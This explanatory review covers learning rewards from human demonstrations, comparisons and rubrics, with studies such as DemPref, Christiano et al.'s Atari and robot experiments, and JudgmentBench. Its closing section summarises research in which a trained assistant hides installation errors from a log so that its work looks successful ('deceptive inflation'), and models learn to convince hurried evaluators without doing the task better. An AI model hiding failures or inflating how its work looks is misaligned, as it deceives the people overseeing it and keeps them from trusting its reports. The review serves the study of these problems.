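### Rewards that an expert's behaviour can't tell apart

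Even perfect demonstrations can fit several reward functions. An expert who builds stable towers quickly never has to choose between speed and stability, so they never show how much of one they would give up for the other.

Suppose each minute of building costs 1 point, and the learner doesn't know whether a standing tower is worth 10 points or 6. With some invented building times, the average rewards are:

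| Builder and method | Minutes | Chance that the tower stands | Reward if a tower is worth 10 | Reward if a tower is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, fast | 1 | 99% | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Expert, careful | 2 | 100% | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Learner, quick | 2 | 50% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Learner, careful | 5 | 95% | 4.5 | 0.7 |

The expert should build fast whether a tower is worth 10 points or 6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they would choose the fast method over the careful one 71 per cent of the time if a tower is worth 10 points and 72 per cent of the time if it is worth 6, so the learner can infer almost nothing about the tower's value by watching them. But the learner needs to know the value, because it should build carefully if a tower is worth 10 points and fast if it is worth 6.

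The learner can find out how much a tower is worth by asking. Suppose it shows the person two attempts, one that produced a standing tower in 9 minutes and one that collapsed after 1 minute. If a tower is worth 10 points, the standing one is better by 2 points, and the person will pick it with probability 0.88. If a tower is worth 6 points, the collapsed one is better by 2 points because it wasted less time, and the person will pick it with the same probability. The learner can expect about 0.47 bits of information from the answer, about a trade-off that the expert would probably never have demonstrated.

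### One demonstration, then questions

The main reason to keep using demonstrations is that each can provide much more information than a comparison, which provides at most one bit. A demonstrator chooses one trajectory out of all those they could have produced. If the learner assigned equal probability to each of 1,000 possible trajectories, seeing which one the person chose would provide about 10 bits, although some of that information would be about details of the path that don't affect the reward.

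Palan and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence in a method called DemPref. The learner assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and initially treats all possible weights as equally likely. It then updates on each demonstration using

$$P(\xi \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \Phi(\xi)\big),$$

where ξ is the demonstrated trajectory, w the weights and Φ(ξ) the total of each feature along the trajectory. The number β is high for a reliable demonstrator and low for an unreliable one. This gives a rough posterior, which the learner refines by asking for comparisons.

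The researchers tested DemPref on a simulated car, a lunar lander and a robot arm, measuring how closely the learned weights matched the true ones. By that measure, one demonstration and 10 comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone for the car, 35 for the lander and 20 for the arm. The paper describes runs of 25 comparisons, so the figures of 30 and 35 presumably come from longer runs.

More demonstrations didn't always help. Three were better than one for the lander and, early on, for the car. For the arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to give good demonstrations with the arm. Extra low-quality demonstrations made the learner more confident in the wrong weights, so it needed more comparisons to correct them.

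DemPref can also include the demonstration as a third option in its questions. The person ranks it against two new trajectories, and the top-ranked option becomes the third option in the next question. This helped most when the original demonstration was poor.

The 15 people with the robot arm trained it to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. They tried both inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations and a basic version of DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They thought DemPref did the task better and significantly preferred it for future use.

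With inverse reinforcement learning, the robot often didn't try to reach the goal. The learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. This did no harm in the training layout, but when the researchers moved the obstacle closer, the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

However, participants didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use, partly because it took about 45 seconds to generate each question. The study is good evidence for adding comparisons to demonstrations, but it had no group that used only comparisons, so the evidence for adding demonstrations to comparisons comes from the simulations.

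### Why demonstrations should come first

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a learner gets at least as much information by collecting demonstrations before comparisons as by doing the reverse. The theorem assumes that the person chooses demonstrations by the exponential rule above, regardless of which questions they have answered, so a given demonstration provides the same evidence whenever it arrives. But the learner can choose better questions if it already has a rough idea of the goal. For example, after seeing someone carry a cup of coffee upright, it doesn't need to ask whether they want the coffee spilled.

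The theorem also assumes that the learner chooses each question by its information gain. The proof is straightforward for a single question but less secure for a series, because choosing the best next question each time doesn't always produce the best series.

In simulations of four tasks, starting with the demonstration was consistently better than starting with the questions, but only slightly. The researchers used one demonstration and 15 questions because extra demonstrations made the order matter even less. Their demonstration was the best of the available trajectories, and a person using a keyboard would be unlikely to match it.

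Jeon and colleagues reached a similar result by letting a simulated learner choose which kind of feedback to request. Demonstrations were best early on, when the learner had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later. Developers of language models usually follow the same order, training on written examples before comparisons.

The theorem doesn't determine how many demonstrations to collect or account for how long they take. It also doesn't cover demonstrations that the learner requests to fill a particular gap, since these depend on what it has already learned.

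### Finding what the demonstrations left out

The learner has to find a gap in the teaching data before it can fill it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for underspecified features, aspects of the task that matter to the person but that the data contain little information about. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pay less attention to how close it gets to a laptop.

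Their method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Suppose the cup is tilted by nearly the same amount in five demonstrations, but its average distance from the laptop is 10, 35, 22, 48 and 15 centimetres. This suggests the person was controlling the tilt and not the distance.

What counts as a lot of variation depends on the feature and the task, so the researchers simulate demonstrators with many different reward functions, only some of which include the laptop. If the observed spread in distances from the laptop is six times as common among simulated demonstrators that ignore the laptop as among those that don't, and the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, there is an 86 per cent chance that the person wasn't controlling the distance.

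The method calculates this kind of probability for every combination of features. Four features have 16 combinations, and eight have 256. A language model keeps the number down by first removing features that most people wouldn't care about, such as the distance to an apple.

A large spread may still mean either that the person doesn't care about the laptop or that they care but were too busy with the cup. The demonstrations can't show which, because the formula multiplies the feature's weight by the person's attention to it, and the product is zero if either is zero.

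The opposite mistake could happen when the set-up keeps a feature nearly constant. If every demonstration starts and ends far from the laptop, the person's distance from it may hardly vary, and they may seem to have controlled that distance carefully when they never thought about it.

In their first study, Merker and colleagues had the robot name the feature it was unsure about and ask for more demonstrations. Twelve people taught a real arm under this condition and two others, in which the robot either asked without explanation or first showed what it would currently do.

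Naming the feature was the only approach that improved the learned reward on average, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra demonstrations without an explanation made it worse by 0.018, and showing the robot's current behaviour was hardly better. When the learner named a feature, it also gave that feature more weight in interpreting the demonstrations, which was justified only because it had asked people to attend to it.

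### Using the gaps to choose comparisons

Asking for another demonstration means asking someone to repeat a task they have already found difficult. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has the robot ask for comparisons instead. The method uses the diagnosis of the demonstrations both to choose the questions and to tell people what to look for.

The posterior from the demonstrations can be a poor starting point for questioning, because it can be confidently wrong about an underspecified feature. Suppose careless demonstrations have left the robot 90 per cent sure that its distance from people doesn't matter. If the person picks the clip in which the robot keeps its distance, and such answers are right 88 per cent of the time, the probability that distance matters rises only from 10 to 45 per cent. Had the robot started at 50 per cent, the same answer would have raised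 the probability to 88 per cent.

Merker and colleagues therefore replace the posterior with what they call an informed prior:

$$P(w \mid o) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(w-\tilde\mu)^\top \tilde\Lambda\,(w-\tilde\mu)\right).$$

This is a bell curve over the weights w, centred at the vector μ̃. The precision matrix Λ̃ determines how tightly the curve is concentrated around that centre. Both depend on o, which measures how well each feature was learned from the demonstrations.

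| Kind of feature | Example | Centre | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Distance to the laptop | From the demonstrations | From the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | Distance to a person | Zero | Zero, so the prior is flat |
| Irrelevant | Distance to an apple | Zero | Higher when the language model is surer that the feature is irrelevant |

A flat prior treats all the allowed weights for distance to a person as equally likely. Since most of the robot's uncertainty is now about that weight, the questions with the highest information gain tend to show clips that differ in that distance, and the robot doesn't need a separate rule to find them.

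The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it when comparing the clips. It then interprets the answer as if the person had considered only that feature.

### How much does it help?

Merker and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, carrying coffee past a laptop and carrying a sharp utensil past a stove. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. A program gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two relevant features, then answered the robot's questions. The researchers measured success by the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the robot ranked highest.

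Across all 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the informed prior beat standard active querying by an average of 13.0 per cent after 5 questions and 11.3 per cent after 10. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after 4 questions in the stove task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person. The averages are a better guide to what to expect, since that was the best result across many combinations and question counts.

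Much of the gain seems to come from discarding misleading evidence. A version that corrected only the irrelevant features did better than the standard method but worse than the full prior. Representing the posterior as a bell curve without correcting it did worse than leaving the posterior unchanged.

Discarding evidence also does harm when the diagnosis is wrong. In one version of the coffee task, the demonstrations had neglected the cup's height above the table, but the method wrongly flagged a feature they had taught well, so the robot had to relearn that feature's weight from comparisons.

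Explanations helped at first, but their effect depended on how many features the demonstrations had neglected. When two features were neglected, the robot did about as well with explanations as without them, but when only one was, its performance peaked after a few questions and then fell. If people look only at the distance to a person, their answers can't show how to weigh that distance against the distance to the laptop. As the robot became more certain that the first distance mattered, it gave less weight to the other features, because the method limits the overall size of the weights. The expert's fast towers left out a similar trade-off. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when to do so.

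Twelve people then took part in the coffee task, answering 10 questions for each of two neglected features. Every participant tried both priors, with and without explanations. The informed prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and using both worked better than using either alone.

Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a scale of 100. Participants still had no clear favourite among the four versions. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked doing the balancing themselves.

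The study shows that people can use this kind of help, but it didn't test the whole method. A program supplied the original demonstrations, and the researchers told the robot which feature those demonstrations had neglected. They also told participants the four goals of the task, so the results don't show whether an explanation helps people who are still working out what they want.

The researchers also compared the workload with that of the 12 people who had given demonstrations in their earlier study. Physical demand averaged 3.8 out of 100 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Total workload was also lower for comparisons, at 17.4 against 24.2, but that difference could be due to chance, and most of it disappeared when the researchers left out physical demand. Comparing therefore seems to have spared people the effort of moving a heavy arm, but there is little evidence that it required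 much less mental effort.

### One formula for different kinds of evidence

A learner that uses demonstrations and comparisons needs a way to add them up. Jeon and colleagues provide one by treating each as a reward-rational choice, meaning that the person picks from a set of options and is more likely to pick those with higher reward. The probability of choosing option c* is

$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}.$$

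Here C is the set of options and r is the reward function. The function ψ maps each option to robot trajectories, because the learner can calculate the reward of a trajectory but not of a push or a sentence. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

| Evidence | Options the person had | Behaviour that the learner scores |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
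| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | The demonstrated trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the arm | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to include the push |

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model when the person chooses between two clips, and the rule DemPref uses for demonstrations when they choose from every possible trajectory. For a correction, the learner assumes that the person preferred the path their push produced to the paths other pushes would have produced.

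How much a person's behavior reveals also depends on the options they had. A choice between a path over the rug and a path around it can't show how much the goal mattered, because both paths reach it. A demonstration of either path can show this, because the person could have gone somewhere else. A correction midway can't show it if every possible correction still ends at the goal.

The learner combines pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities. Each piece can have its own β, so that a careful answer counts for more than an awkward demonstration. Bıyık and colleagues normally used 0.02 for demonstrations and, in effect, 1 for comparisons. With those settings, a 2-point advantage multiplies the odds of choosing a clip by 7.4, but the odds of demonstrating one trajectory rather than another by only 1.04.

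Multiplying assumes that the person's errors are independent once the reward is known. This may not hold if they misjudge the distance to the laptop from where they are standing, since the same mistake could affect both their demonstration and their later corrections.

Learning from a demonstration also requires an assumption about what else the person could have done, and a wrong assumption can lead to the wrong reward. A comparison avoids this problem because the learner chooses both clips itself. For example, a learner that assumed the block-stacking expert was as clumsy as itself would infer from their speed that they didn't mind if the tower fell.

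## How well has learning from comparisons worked in practice?

In the founding experiment with deep neural networks, Christiano and colleagues asked people to make thousands of comparisons. They first took 15 tasks that already had a score, hid the score from the program, and used it only to measure how well the program had learned. They then tried goals for which no score existed.

### Tasks with a hidden score

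Eight of the tasks used simulated robots, including Hopper, and seven used Atari video games. For each task, people compared one- to two-second clips of the program's behavior as it trained. Most of the judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they typically answered in three to five seconds. Before judging a game, they played it for five minutes. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

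The program asked questions most often at the beginning. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed random movements from before training. The rate then fell steadily and had halved by two million time steps. This schedule gave the reward model a rough estimate of the goal early on, but saved some questions for behaviour that only appeared later.

The researchers also removed other clues to the goal. In the standard robot tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad, so they let attempts continue after a fall. In the games, they blacked out the part of the screen that shows the score.

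With 700 comparisons, the program did nearly as well on all eight robot tasks as one trained on the true score, though its progress was less stable. To see how much human error mattered, the researchers also had a separate program make the comparisons by looking up the hidden true score. Human answers ranged from half as useful as these perfect answers to equally useful, depending on the task.

On one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, comparisons from people worked better than those from the perfect judge. The instructions told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this helped it learn to move. The hidden score also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

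The robot results based on human judgments are less certain than the others, because each comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of five. On two of the eight tasks, one of the researchers did the judging to save time.

With 1,400 perfect answers, the program slightly outperformed one trained on the true score. This can happen because the reward model learns to reward behaviour that usually leads to success, which makes the goal easier to find. In the published version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues add that the difference may instead come from technical settings, such as the scale of the rewards.

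### Where the games were harder

Each Atari game took 5,500 human comparisons, and the results were mixed. In BeamRider and Pong, training on 3,300 perfect answers matched or nearly matched training on the true score. In Seaquest and Qbert, the program came close to matching it but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the program never matched it, though it improved a great deal and often cleared the first level of Space Invaders.

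Human answers usually worked as well as perfect ones or slightly worse. In many games, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as 3,300 perfect ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human answers did worse because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other, and worked at uneven rates, which left too many answers covering the same stage of training.

Qbert was the clearest failure. With human judges, the program never got past the first level, possibly because a clip of under two seconds from this game is confusing to watch. In Enduro, a racing game, the program taught by people did better than one that learned from the true score with a similar algorithm. The score rewards overtaking, which a beginner almost never manages by accident, so a program trained on it has little to learn from. People tended to reward any progress towards passing a car.

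### Goals with no score

The second part of the experiment tested three goals closer to those the method is meant for. One was Hopper's backflip, which took 900 comparisons. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, which also took less than an hour of human time. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught the program to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. It stayed almost exactly alongside them for much of the time, but changes in the background disrupted this.

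The researchers gave all the feedback for these three behaviours themselves. They knew how the method worked and exactly what they wanted, and they judged success by watching the results. The evidence that untrained people can teach a program comes only from the tasks that had a score, so it doesn't show whether they could teach a goal without one.

The answers were also cheap. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Better questions could therefore have saved at most $36 per game.

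### Removing one part at a time

The researchers removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In all these tests, a program gave perfect answers, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game.

Asking all the questions at the start worked badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced a program that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. Early clips show unskilled play, so answers about them probably taught the reward model that missing the ball is bad but taught it little about winning a point. As the program improved, it reached situations that the reward model had not been trained to score. New comparisons during training correct this because they cover the program's current behavior.

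Another test trained the reward model to predict each clip's exact total reward instead of which of two clips was better. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, although an exact score contains more information. The researchers think this is because rewards on these tasks vary enormously in size, which makes them harder to predict than which clip did better. In the games, where the researchers had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

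The scores in this test contained no human error, so the result is separate from the finding by Shah and colleagues that people compare more accurately than they score. It suggests that comparisons can also be easier for a neural network to learn from. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

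For the robots, the researchers also tried comparing single moments instead of clips, but the program learned much less from the same number of answers. It learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame. Judges needed some time just to understand a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, their time grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers used the shortest clips for which judging time grew in this way.

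In the last test, the researchers picked questions at random instead of by disagreement among three reward models, and the program learned better on some tasks.

### Two flips in one jump

A double backflip is harder to teach than a single one because the reward depends on what has already happened. Halfway through its second rotation, Hopper may be in the same position and moving at the same speed as halfway through its first. A reward model that takes only the current state as input must give both moments the same reward.

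Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, let the reward at each moment depend on everything that has happened in the clip so far. They also dropped the assumption that every moment counts equally, since a person watching a clip may decide mainly on the fall at the end. In the Bradley-Terry formula, they replaced the plain sum of rewards with

$$R = \sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t,$$

where r̂_t is the reward at time t given the clip up to that point, and w_t is the importance of that moment given the whole clip. If r̂_t depends only on the present and every w_t is 1, this is the ordinary model. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, calculates both.

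Hopper learned the double backflip from 300 comparisons, in three rounds of 100. It failed when the reward model used only information about the present moment. The researchers again made the comparisons themselves.

The fall from 900 comparisons to 300 overstates the reduction in human feedback. The clips in the later study were three seconds long, so its 300 pairs contain 30 minutes of video, compared with 45 minutes for the 900 pairs in the earlier study. Hopper also started with a period of exploration that gave the judges more varied behaviour to compare.

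Kim and colleagues also ran a more systematic test on 12 tasks, in which programs learned from recorded movements that people had compared. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, Ant averaged 49 across four mazes with the new reward model, 20 with the ordinary one, and 59 when trained on the task's own score. With a robot arm, the two reward models did about equally well, succeeding in 75 and 73 per cent of attempts. The benefit of remembering the past therefore seems to depend on the task.

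Their results also suggest that a selection rule may do less well with people than with simulated judges, which most tests of such rules have used. On four walking and hopping tasks, the ordinary reward model averaged 80 when a program answered the questions and 62 when people did. People and the program often disagreed. In one pair of clips, for example, the program preferred the one in which Ant was nearer the goal, although Ant had flipped over, while the person chose the other.

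### One video instead of comparisons

A rival approach starts from a recording of the whole task. In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) showed a person 0.3-second clips of Hopper beside the matching moments of a backflip video, and asked the person to rate their similarity from 1 to 5. A neural network learned to predict these ratings, and its predictions became the reward. The video doesn't have to show which forces to apply at the joints, so this approach avoids one of the main difficulties of demonstrating.

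The researchers compared this with Christiano and colleagues' method, using 350 human answers for each. They also trained a program on a hand-written backflip formula and used that formula to score all three resulting programs.

| Method | Human answers | Backflips in 8 seconds | Best score on the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formula | None | 2 | 19,860 |
| One video and similarity ratings | 350 | 2 | 3,365 |
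| Comparisons | 350 | 1 | 2,064 |

The video helped, but the test favoured it. The demonstration was a recording of the program trained on the formula, so somebody had to write a reward function before the method could start. The 350 comparisons were also well under half the number that Hopper needed to learn backflips in 2017. In addition, a rating from 1 to 5 can provide up to 2.3 bits, compared with one bit for a comparison, though most early ratings were 1s, so they provided less.

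The formula is also a poor measure. The program trained on it scored almost six times as high as the one that learned from the video, but both did two backflips.

A second test is closer to how people might use the method. Gandhi and colleagues used a YouTube video of a person doing a backflip and 365 ratings to teach Hopper to flip. The person has two legs and Hopper has one, so the judge had to decide what counted as similar. The test had no comparison group, but it shows that a video of a very different body can be a good enough example.

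### Summaries and instructions

Language models have the same problem as Hopper, since no formula measures whether a summary is good. The simplest way to teach a model to summarize is imitation, in which it learns to predict each word of summaries that people wrote. But the penalty for missing a word depends only on the probability the model gave it, not on how much the mistake matters. If a person wrote that a council "rejected" a plan, a model that predicted "refused" and one that predicted "approved" can receive the same penalty.

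In a comparison, a person sees whole summaries the model wrote, including the mistakes it tends to make. They can ignore a change of wording and mark down a change of meaning. They can also reward a summary better than any they could have written.

Jan Leike, who worked on the 2017 experiment, writes in his post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that he had thought it fairly likely that learning from comparisons wouldn't work at all, and that getting it to work on Atari took a lot of tuning. He considers the 2020 summarisation research the first convincing demonstration that it works on language models, and on a goal as vague as a good summary. In that research, Stiennon and colleagues found that a model trained on comparisons outperformed much larger models that had only imitated written summaries.

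InstructGPT, in 2022, applied the method to following general instructions. According to Leike, it took about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, and it raised people's preference for the model's answers by as much as making the model over 100 times larger. Comparisons may not account for all of that gain, because the training began with written examples. Leike also points out that 300,000 episodes is few enough for people to label every one by hand. The reward model therefore mainly saved labour for InstructGPT, but it was indispensable in the 2017 experiment because the games required far more practice than anyone could watch.

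### Human comparisons beside other rewards

Developers now have several alternatives to human comparisons. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result by comparing an answer with the known solution or running code against tests. *RubricHub* (2026) describes how these checkable rewards emerged alongside methods based on human comparisons. Automatic checks of this kind can't grade a condolence letter, so researchers have recently turned to rubrics for such tasks. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "mentions the deadline" or "doesn't invent a source". A language model checks whether a response meets each one, and the results add up to a reward.

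*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models trained on preferences suit many tasks but need people's answers and can be opaque, while checkable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. Even when a machine can check the outcome, somebody has to decide what to reward, since a developer may also care about the style or length of a correct answer, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. The same paper adds that rubrics make the reward depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

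AI can also make comparisons. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, a language model uses written principles to provide preferences that would otherwise come from people.

How much developers still use human comparisons is hard to establish. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) states that most providers depend heavily on them, but that there is little transparency about the process. DeepSeek, a large Chinese developer, has described moving away from them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on one of its model families, the company stopped using conventional reward models trained on large amounts of human feedback. It uses simple checks where it can and rubrics for everything else, with the model under training as its own judge. Training improves the model's judging along with its answers.

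DeepSeek says that this works better and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations, so people still provide some of the data, but far less of it. A model that grades its own arguments may miss the same flaws it missed while writing them.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes earlier systems that turn people's preferences into scoring criteria. Such systems could combine the ease of comparing with the clarity of a written list, as long as the criteria capture why people chose as they did.

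### Lawyers with and without a rubric

To write a good rubric, an expert has to spell out what makes work good, and comparisons avoid this difficulty. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in law. They had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause in a client's favour, and told it to make each answer excellent, good or intermediate. Then 51 practising lawyers judged the answers. A lawyer scored three answers with a rubric written by other legal experts on some tasks, and compared three answers in pairs on others.

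| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the order is exactly as intended, and 0 means no relationship. About a third of single comparisons went against the intended order, but many of these errors cancelled out when the researchers pooled the comparisons. Pooling helped the rubrics little. On about three-quarters of the individual criteria, two answers of different quality got the same number of points, so the rubrics often missed what made one answer better.

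But the better answers were also usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer, and estimated that about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that applied to the whole study, comparisons would put about 56 per cent of pairs in the intended order without help from length, hardly more than the rubrics did. This may be too harsh on comparisons, since a thorough legal answer often has to be long, and length may have helped the rubric scores too.

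The intended order is also only a proxy for quality, since it came from the instructions to the model. The rubrics may have measured something else that matters to a client. They can also show why an answer fell short, which a preference alone can't.

Yang and colleagues tested how well people evaluate answers, but didn't train a model on either kind of judgment. They cite other research in which models trained on rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based rewards. No one has yet run the same test on legal work, where experts may recognise a persuasive argument without being able to list what makes it persuasive. Yang and colleagues' data would make that test possible, because the same group of lawyers used both methods on the same tasks.

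## When are human judgments a poor guide to the goal?

A learner that fits people's comparisons perfectly has learned what they pick, which can differ from what they want. People may be unable to tell which behaviour is better, or may see only part of each one. They may also answer by a different rule from the one the learner assumes, or contradict themselves. More answers will average out careless mistakes but won't fix the other problems, and well-chosen questions can lead the learner to the wrong goal sooner.

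### Is judging easier than producing?

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" could mean that it takes less labour or fewer insights. If this is true, people can train a system to do things they can't do themselves. They also don't have to work out which of a thousand actions led to success, because the system does that by trial and error.

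They note an exception for answers that are only "yes" or "no", which give the judge so little to inspect that checking the answer can take as much work as finding it. They argue that asking for an explanation makes checking the easier task again, because people can usually check an explanation more easily than they can write one.

John Wentworth, who also works on AI alignment, thinks people are much worse at judging than this suggests. He expects that if he researched his own keyboard, chair or refrigerator in depth, he would find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He missed them in the shop because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them. A badly placed screen, for example, makes people hold their necks at an awkward angle without noticing. The pain comes later, and it takes some thought to trace it to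 the screen.

The usual reply is that the assumption only requires judging to be easier than making, and judging can still be hard. A buyer who misses a chair's flaws can still sit in it to find out whether it's comfortable, which is far easier than building one. Hidden flaws would count against the assumption only if the buyer could make a better chair more easily than they could spot the flaws in this one.

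This reply seems right about chairs, but it doesn't settle whether judgments are good enough to train on. Wentworth answers that a single missed flaw can be decisive. If an AI system needs some property to be safe and people can't check for it, checking the other properties won't make the system safe.

A related problem is that most plans that convince a reviewer may not work. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ ten-page safety plans would convince a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A plan drawn at random from the convincing ones would almost certainly fail. Human planners do better than a random draw because they are mostly trying to write a plan that works, so their mistakes are honest ones. A program trained only to win approval gets the same reward whether or not its convincing plan works.

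But nobody knows the real numbers, and there should be fewer convincing failures as reviewers get more time and help. Leike doubts that unaided people could reject every bad plan, but he is more optimistic about people who use AI systems to help them look for flaws.

The idea that checking is easier than producing draws heavily on mathematics. A proof that took years to find may take only an afternoon to check. Computer scientists use the name NP for a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Solving a large sudoku, for example, may take a very long search, but checking the solution only requires looking at each row, column and box once. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are much harder to solve than to check, although nobody has proved it.

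Wentworth points out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Choosing the refrigerator that best serves someone's long-term interests isn't one of them, because nobody can write down the test the refrigerator has to pass. Even a valid proof that one model was best wouldn't help much, since the buyer would still have to check its assumptions about their interests. The analogy with NP therefore covers only goals with a known test, which a computer can often run without human comparisons.

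### The copied picture

Christiano describes a task in which judging is harder than producing. Someone asks a system for an original picture, and the system copies an existing one with a few changes. The system needs only one source to make the copy, but the judge has to compare the picture with every possible source to establish that it is original. With ten million candidates and one second for each, that would take about 116 days.

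The difficulty remains when the judge compares two pictures. If the copy is better drawn than an honest attempt, the judge will probably prefer it, and the reward model will learn to favour copies of good pictures. Even a judge who is smarter than the system, as Christiano assumes, can make this mistake, because only the system has information about how it made the picture.

One remedy is to give the judge that information. If the system looked at a particular painting while it worked, its designers can show the judge that painting, so the judge has only one comparison to make. This is much harder if the system memorised the painting during training, because there may be no record of it looking at anything. Christiano suggests also training the system to point out which existing images its picture most resembles, but this gives the system conflicting aims, because pointing out the source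 will sometimes lower its score.

### When the judge sees only part of what happened

The judge of the copied picture at least sees all of it, but people often see only part of what a system did. The evaluators who thought a simulated gripper was holding an object, for example, couldn't see that the gripper was only in front of the object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what a learner will do if it assumes that the person giving such judgments saw everything.

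In one example, an assistant is supposed to install software, and the person reads only the log. The assistant can add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention the software, the person can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −6, and no attempt 0. Installation works half the time. A person who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, so they value an empty log at −0.6 on average.

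| What the assistant does | Average true reward | Average reward as it looks to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and reports errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person comparing an empty log with a visible error has a 99 per cent chance of picking the empty log, even though the failure it hides is worse. The learner therefore infers that hiding errors is best. It would avoid this mistake only if the person believed that at least 83 per cent of empty logs hid a failure.

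More comparisons don't help. Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited answers, the learner recovers

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec s\,' \sim B(\cdot \mid \vec O(\vec s))}\big[G(\vec s\,')\big].$$

Here s⃗ is everything that happened, O⃗(s⃗) is the part the person saw, and B is the person's belief about what happened given what they saw. G is the true total reward. The learner gets the average of G under B, which is how good the behaviour looks to the person. Active querying would only help it learn this function faster.

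Their main theorem covers cases where training produces behaviour that looks best but isn't, and the behaviour that is best doesn't look best. Compared with the best behaviour, the trained behaviour must then show "deceptive inflation", "overjustification" or both. Deceptive inflation means looking better by making people overestimate the result more than they otherwise would. Overjustification means giving up real reward so that people underestimate the result less.

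The proof follows from the definitions. How good a behaviour looks minus how good it is equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The trained behaviour looks better than the best behaviour but is actually worse, so this difference is larger for the trained behaviour. It must therefore have a higher average overestimate, a lower average underestimate, or both. In the table, hiding errors raises the average overestimate from 0 to 2.7.

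Overjustification can look like honesty. In another of their examples, the installer prints nothing when it succeeds, and a suspicious person takes the missing output as a sign that the assistant did nothing. So the assistant learns to print a long log that the person would rather not see. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

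If the learner knows what the person believes when they see each log, it can sometimes correct for this. In four simulated settings, the ordinary learner never found the best behaviour, while a corrected one found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction can't always work, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so no answer about logs can show how much the person minds the hiding. A real learner would also have to find out what each person believes, which is itself difficult.

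These tests used a program in place of a human evaluator. For evidence from real evaluators, Lang and colleagues cite Wen and others (2024), who found that training language models on human approval made them better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check, but no better at the task.

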